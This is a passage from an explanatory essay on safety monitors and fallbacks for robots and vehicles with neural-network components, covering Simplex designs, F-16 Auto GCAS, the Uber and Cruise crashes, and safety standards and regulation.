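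On its own, the safety layer can only order a full stop, and it cannot determine which obstacles are in the car's way. Synergistic Simplex therefore lets it use one output of the neural network, the lane positions. If an obstacle is in the next lane, the car stops accelerating instead of coming to a full stop.

Bansal and colleagues tested both designs in a driving simulator. They made the network miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its commands from a run on an empty road. They ran each combination ten times:

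| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

The safety layer prevented every collision, and the lane information removed most of the needless stops. The samples are small, however, and ten runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 26 percent. In the first test, both protected cars stopped in front of the obstacle and stayed there. In a different simulator, the safety layer gave the planner the obstacle's location, and the car got past it in 29 of 39 runs.

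Designers normally forbid a safety layer to use anything from the unverified network, so Bansal and colleagues had to show when such use is acceptable, which they do by examining how information flows through the software. The safety layer must not use a function that feeds the network's obstacle detection, because a fault there could make both miss an obstacle. It may use lane detection, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection receives the other's output. If only obstacle detection fails, the guarantee of Perception Simplex still holds.

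If both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Suppose that wrong lanes cause an accident in 20 percent of cases by themselves, that an unprotected car hits a missed obstacle in 90 percent, and that wrong lanes mislead the safety layer half of the time. With both faults present, the formulas in the paper give an accident probability of 20 percent for Perception Simplex, 56 percent for Synergistic Simplex and 92 percent for the network alone. (The three starting figures are invented.)

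Bansal and colleagues consider this acceptable because a car that has lost track of its lanes is in danger anyway, and the older design did not guarantee safety in that case either. But by independence they mean only that no information passes between the two functions. Both use the same sensor data, and in the experiment both belonged to one large network, so low sun could cause both to fail at once. The paper does not measure how often they fail together, which a car maker would need to know.

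The guarantees of both designs also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. The designs therefore address one part of the objection well, the case where the laser measures an obstacle that the network misses. They do not help if the laser beam passes through a glass door, and the assumption about motion can fail in a hospital corridor, where most obstacles are people walking.

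### When the fallback does harm

A nuclear reactor has a safe state because operators can shut it down. Littlewood and Rushby point out that in systems without a safe state, a monitor only turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which may also be dangerous, so something else has to take over that function. An airliner has other engines and computers that can do this, but a hospital robot usually has no such backup.

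Cutting the power and applying the brakes is usually safe on a wheeled robot. A walking robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it collapses without power. If a robot weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 410 joules, more than seven times the kinetic energy of a 300-pound delivery robot moving at 0.9 metres per second. A monitor that cuts a walking robot's power might therefore put a patient standing next to it in more danger than if the monitor had done nothing.

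Suppose the walking robot would have one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours, its monitor has a coverage of 0.99, and one fall in 20 injures somebody. Then *r* is at most 0.95, and by the formula for total harm, real failures still cause about 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> injuries per hour. If the monitor also cuts the power needlessly once a week, the resulting falls add about 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> injuries per hour, five times as many. If it does this more often than about once in 53 hours, the robot is safer without the monitor.

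A better fallback would let the robot crouch or sit down before the power goes off. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends choosing the lowest-risk response for the task at hand. But to crouch safely, the robot needs working balance software, even when the monitor has just flagged a fault. Engineers then have to verify this software as part of the fallback, and it is far more complicated than a brake. This makes the fourth premise harder to reconcile with the first.

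A monitor can avoid some halts by using a milder intervention first. Cofer's monitors, for example, can slow the aircraft before stopping it, because an aircraft standing on a runway is itself a hazard. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct its estimate.

The right fallback may also depend on where the robot is. For the delivery robot, stopping is safe almost everywhere except in the fire door. If the monitor raises an alarm while the robot is halfway through, the robot should leave the doorway on whichever side is clear and stop there. The monitor then has to detect that the robot is in a doorway and which side is clear, and a mistake about either could make the robot drive into someone.

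## Monitored robots in service and the rules for them

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has one of the longest service records of any monitor that can take control of a vehicle. When an F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. The arrangement is the same as in Simplex, except that the unverified component is a person instead of a planner.

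### A pull-up at the last moment

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, usually because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. Engineers first tried warnings, but Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told Air Force Magazine that six warning systems had not changed the F-16's accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and the warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

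Auto GCAS needs no response from the pilot, who loads a digital map of terrain heights before takeoff. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes what the software then does in flight:

1. It scans the map ahead of the aircraft and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a simple profile of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now. The prediction includes the delay before the aircraft responds, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g and the climb that follows.
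3. It compares this path with the terrain profile, allowing for errors in both.
4. If the path touches the profile, the autopilot carries out the recovery.

The software, like the delivery robot's braking monitor, therefore checks whether the fallback would still work, not just whether the aircraft is low.

A fixed minimum height would work badly. Suppose an F-16 flying at 200 metres per second can pull up with a net acceleration of 4 g. If we ignore the roll and the delay, it loses about 140 metres before levelling out from a 30-degree dive, but about 510 metres from a 60-degree dive. A system that intervened at 510 metres would be just in time in the steep dive but 3.7 seconds too early in the shallow one. The F-22 programme nevertheless used a preset altitude, which is simpler but less precise, for its own version.

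To find out when an intervention would come too early, the developers asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*). According to Burns, pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. The developers set the system to intervene when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A pilot who intends to pull up will normally have done so by then, but the computer can still save the aircraft.

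The recovery also has to be abrupt, because a gentle one would need more height and have to start earlier. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a consensus that an intervention is free of nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". A safety filter that corrected the dive gradually might therefore be less acceptable to pilots, although it would change their commands less at any one moment.

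The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions only third. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it can't prevent collisions while it is off. Skoog adds that the system should manoeuvre only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make the situation worse, so it also checks its own data and commands for errors.

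The developers had a lot of evidence that the fallback worked. Over the 22 years to 2009, an experimental F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. For the next series of flights, engineers simulated every run beforehand and began with at least 4 seconds of reaction time to spare. They then reduced that margin in steps, keeping it at 1.5 seconds or more.

### Twelve saves

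AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's lower count may just be older, since its page is undated and an earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots.

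The individual cases are convincing. In May 2016, a trainee pilot blacked out in a turn during a practice dogfight over the American Southwest. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that Auto GCAS had already started to roll the aircraft upright when he woke, heard his instructor calling "recover", and pulled up himself.

However, the number of saves does not measure the system's coverage, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. Lyons and colleagues write that its designers wanted it to prevent up to 98 percent of past accidents of this kind. Even success in all of its first 12 real emergencies would be consistent with coverage as low as 78 percent.

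Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. If it prevents 98 percent of collisions, pilots would have to get into danger 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. At 78 percent, four and a half times as often would be enough.

Collision with the ground is a relatively easy hazard to guard against. The ground does not move, and engineers can map it in advance. They also know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and the same manoeuvre works in nearly every dive because the sky above is usually empty. A few seconds later the aircraft is safe and the pilot can take back control. A hospital corridor has few of these advantages because the obstacles are mostly people, whose positions cannot be mapped in advance.

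Even in the air, the advantages disappear when the problem changes slightly. Pulling up could cause a collision with another aircraft, so a companion system that prevents mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres and coordinates them with the other aircraft. When Air Force Magazine interviewed Burns, her team was still working out how to stop the two systems from giving conflicting commands. She thought a heavily loaded transport aircraft, which climbs slowly, might do better to turn to the side than to try to clear a mountain.

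Auto GCAS also shares equipment with the aircraft it protects. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor cautioned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. He said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails. Such common-cause failures limit any monitor's coverage.

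Other operators evidently find the record persuasive. Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy will install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Uber's suppressed braking

Uber also tried to avoid needless interventions, but its method left its test cars without effective emergency braking. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with a driving system still under development, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

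The software detected Herzberg about six seconds before the collision but kept changing how it classified her. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her previous movements. It therefore could not determine that she was walking into the car's path, and it did not slow down.

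The Uber car's software determined that hard braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. (Streetsblog USA, reporting on documents the board released later, gives 1.2 seconds.) By then the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, but it could still have slowed down. Instead, a function called "action suppression" held back the brakes. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

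Dr. Humphreys, quoted in UT Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, estimated that braking for 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 miles per hour. The car would then have hit the pedestrian with about 69 percent less kinetic energy.

Volvo had built a separate monitor and fallback into the car. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factory equipment included collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but neither was active. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to concern that Volvo's radars could interfere with Uber's sensors. Uber also told investigators that it disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). Volvo's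 system might not have saved Herzberg, but it would not have depended on Uber's changing classifications.

That left the test driver as the fallback. KQED reports that she intervened less than a second before the crash and began to brake only after it. Like the F-16's warning systems, this fallback was weak because it depended on a person who might be unable to respond.

The argument for monitors assumes that the monitor acts in time and that the fallback works, and neither assumption held in the crash. Uber reasonably wanted to avoid needless braking, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. The F-16's developers had the same concern and also delayed their system's intervention. But they measured how long they could wait and still save the aircraft, whereas Uber's software held back the brakes after the last chance to avoid the collision had passed.

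### The Cruise car that pulled over

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi's fallback manoeuvre injured a pedestrian. A human-driven car had hit her and thrown her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. As its fallback, it then tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries (Fortune, 2024).

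Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the impact, and that it could not have predicted that the other car would throw her into its lane. The fatal error in Uber's software was therefore absent here. The problems began after the collision:

- The taxi's software lost the pedestrian. Carrier Management (2024) reports that most of her body was outside the view of the lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects.
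- A side camera still showed her feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.
- The software mistook the frontal collision for one from the side, for which its response was to pull over.
- It also had the taxi's position wrong and did not recognise that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb.

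Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or their maintenance. The monitor detected the collision, but the software then had to choose between two fallbacks. That choice depended on what the taxi had hit, where the pedestrian was and which lane the taxi was in, and the software got all three wrong.

Cruise's recall notice to the NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes how its cars decided whether to pull over or stay where they were after a collision. The decision depended on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. In the notice, Cruise acknowledges that a car could pull over when it should have stayed put, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it.

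Stopping in the lane and pulling over both carry risks. A car stopped in a traffic lane can be hit by another, so pulling over is probably better after a minor scrape. But after a collision there is good reason to doubt the software's picture of the scene, and more of that picture has to be right to move the car safely than to keep it still. IoT World Today quotes the investigation's view that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

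The delivery robot therefore needs an exception to its rule of moving away from the fire door after an alarm. If it has just bumped into something, it should stop and call a nurse instead, because it may have hit someone's foot.

The Cruise case also shows why a regulator needs the complete record of an intervention. In its early communication with some regulators, Cruise said that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian but did not mention the dragging. Someone who knew only that the car had stopped would have counted the fallback as a success. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that the omission was part of the reason.

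Cruise commissioned both Exponent's technical investigation and a legal one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. This is a reason for caution about who knew what, but less so about the mechanical sequence, because Exponent's findings are unflattering to Cruise and match the recall notice.

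### Speed limits that let robots speed

Monitors can also fail because of mistakes in very simple checks. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) draw on their team's ten years of testing more than 25 autonomous systems at Carnegie Mellon University. The testers altered values in recorded messages, replayed them to the robot's software and checked whether it still obeyed conditions such as a speed limit.

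In several systems, a negative speed or a value that was not a number made the robot break its limit. A developer can easily make this mistake by rejecting only requested speeds above 2 metres per second. That check will accept −5, and the robot will reverse at 5 metres per second.

In ArduPilot, an open-source system for drones, the speed in each direction stayed within the limit but the overall speed did not. Suppose a version of the corridor robot can also move sideways, and its monitor limits the speed in each direction to 2 metres per second. If the robot moves forwards and sideways at 1.8 metres per second each, both values pass, but its overall speed is 2.5 metres per second. By the braking formula, it would need about 2 metres of free space instead of 1.31.

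Proof or exhaustive testing would find both mistakes, so the mistakes do not refute the premise that a monitor can be simple enough to verify. But someone has to do that proof or testing, and most of the systems the team tested had no testable safety specification. One exception was an unmanned ground vehicle, where testers who watched only for software crashes would have missed 22 of the 27 bugs.

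Developers may not correct a fault even after it is found. The team reported that the arm of an assistive robot could hit the robot's body. The developers left the fault in place, and the arm later hit the body during use, damaging the end of the arm beyond repair.

### Aircraft rules and the learned component

Standards bodies have started to write rules for monitored systems. Most are voluntary, but a regulator or customer may require a company to follow them.

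Aviation has the strictest starting point. Assured Autonomy explains that civil certification assumes developers can completely specify and verify a component's correct behaviour before it operates. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. One method is to look for code that the requirements-based tests never ran, because it may do something the requirements don't call for.

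This method does not work for a neural network. Cofer notes that nothing in a learned component's code can be traced to a requirement, and that engineers cannot yet rely on formal methods instead. The weights determine most of the network's behaviour, so a test that runs every line of code may exercise very little of that behaviour.

ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, sets out how to bound the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions", which can include learned components, by placing monitors around those functions. A 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. In effect, the standard moves the burden of proof from the complex function to the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

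According to Cofer, the eventual aim is for the US Federal Aviation Administration to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that a manufacturer can keep changing the complex function without having the whole aircraft recertified. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a supplier that updates its planner every month but leaves the verified braking monitor unchanged, so that the evidence for the monitor would still hold after each update.

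Waiving a new assessment when the planner is updated is attractive but works only if the monitor is nearly perfect. Suppose the monitor and fallback prevent 98 percent of the planner's dangerous failures, and an update makes these failures ten times as frequent, from one in 1,000 hours to one in 100. The rate of failures that are not prevented also rises tenfold, from 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour, even though the monitor is unchanged. A regulator that waives the assessment should therefore require either very strong evidence of the monitor's coverage or a limit on how much worse the planner may become.

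Cofer's company, Collins Aerospace, claims that its architecture meets the standard's requirement that any unexpected behavior that remains in a learned component have no effect on safety. Its engineers used formal specifications to generate, with a proof of correctness, the software that selects a monitor and the software that decides whether to slow or stop the aircraft. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration alone, but it does not prove that the monitors' position estimates are right, which depends on GPS, cameras and runway markings.

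### Rules for cars

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. It was first published in 2020 and is now in at least its third edition. It requires a safety case but leaves the developer free to choose the design. Zizyte and colleagues report that it also requires fault injection and run-time monitoring. The monitoring must check whether the system responds correctly to faults and whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold.

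For the corridor robot, one such assumption is that the brakes can slow it at 2 metres per second squared. A supplier that followed UL 4600 would have to monitor whether this stays true, for example by recording how far the robot travels each time it brakes hard. The supplier would also have to inject faults, such as a frozen laser reading, and show that the robot responds safely. Zizyte and colleagues recommend having a monitor check the safety conditions during every injected fault, but the standard does not require this.

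ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any malfunction. A camera may work as designed and still not recognise an unusual pedestrian, or a specification may leave out a situation that occurs on the road. The developer has to look for such situations, reduce the risk from those it finds, and argue that the risk from those it has not found is acceptably low.

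ISO 21448 therefore bears more on the second premise, that the monitor checks the right condition, than on the first. A monitor can help reduce the risk, but its own sensors and specification can also be inadequate. The Cruise taxi's sensors, for example, were working, but its post-collision rule still led to the wrong response. The standard does not prescribe a coverage figure for deciding whether a monitor is good enough, so the developer has to justify one.

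### Rules for robots

A new edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, appeared in 2025. It concentrates on safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, and requires each to be reliable enough for the risk it controls. Engineers usually express this reliability as a performance level. Level d, for example, means between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup> dangerous failures per hour.

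This approach suits an unverified planner because the planner does not need a performance level if the safety argument relies only on the speed limit and the stop. But the 10<sup>−7</sup> figure describes how often the safety function itself fails, mainly through hardware faults, not how often the robot hurts somebody. A speed limit could meet level d and still be too high for a robot carrying a sharp tool. The figure is therefore not comparable with the same number for the whole delivery robot, whose rate of harm also depends on whether the monitor detects the danger and whether stopping helps.

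ISO 10218 is also written for industrial settings, so meeting it would not by itself justify using a robot on a hospital ward.

ISO started a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. Cutting the power makes a walking robot fall, so a standard for these robots has to define what counts as a safe stop and what evidence a manufacturer needs for balance software that must keep working during an emergency. Until these questions are settled, a hospital that buys a walking robot cannot simply rely on an emergency-stop rating designed for a robot arm bolted to the floor.

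Unlike these standards, the EU Machinery Regulation is law. The EU adopted it in 2023 to replace an older directive, and it applies from 20 January 2027. It prohibits autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour from acting outside their defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data about the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and to keep the data for a year. Such records would help investigators reconstruct what a monitor did, for which they relied heavily on the company in the Cruise case.

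The regulation is strictest where machine learning performs the safety function itself. If a safety component has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, the manufacturer must involve an independent assessment body in approving it. On a plain reading, a learned planner behind a conventional braking monitor would not trigger this rule, because the monitor, not the planner, performs the safety function. Replacing that monitor with a learned failure detector could trigger it, although manufacturers may dispute whether a network whose weights no longer change is "self-evolving". Suppliers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep their monitors simple.
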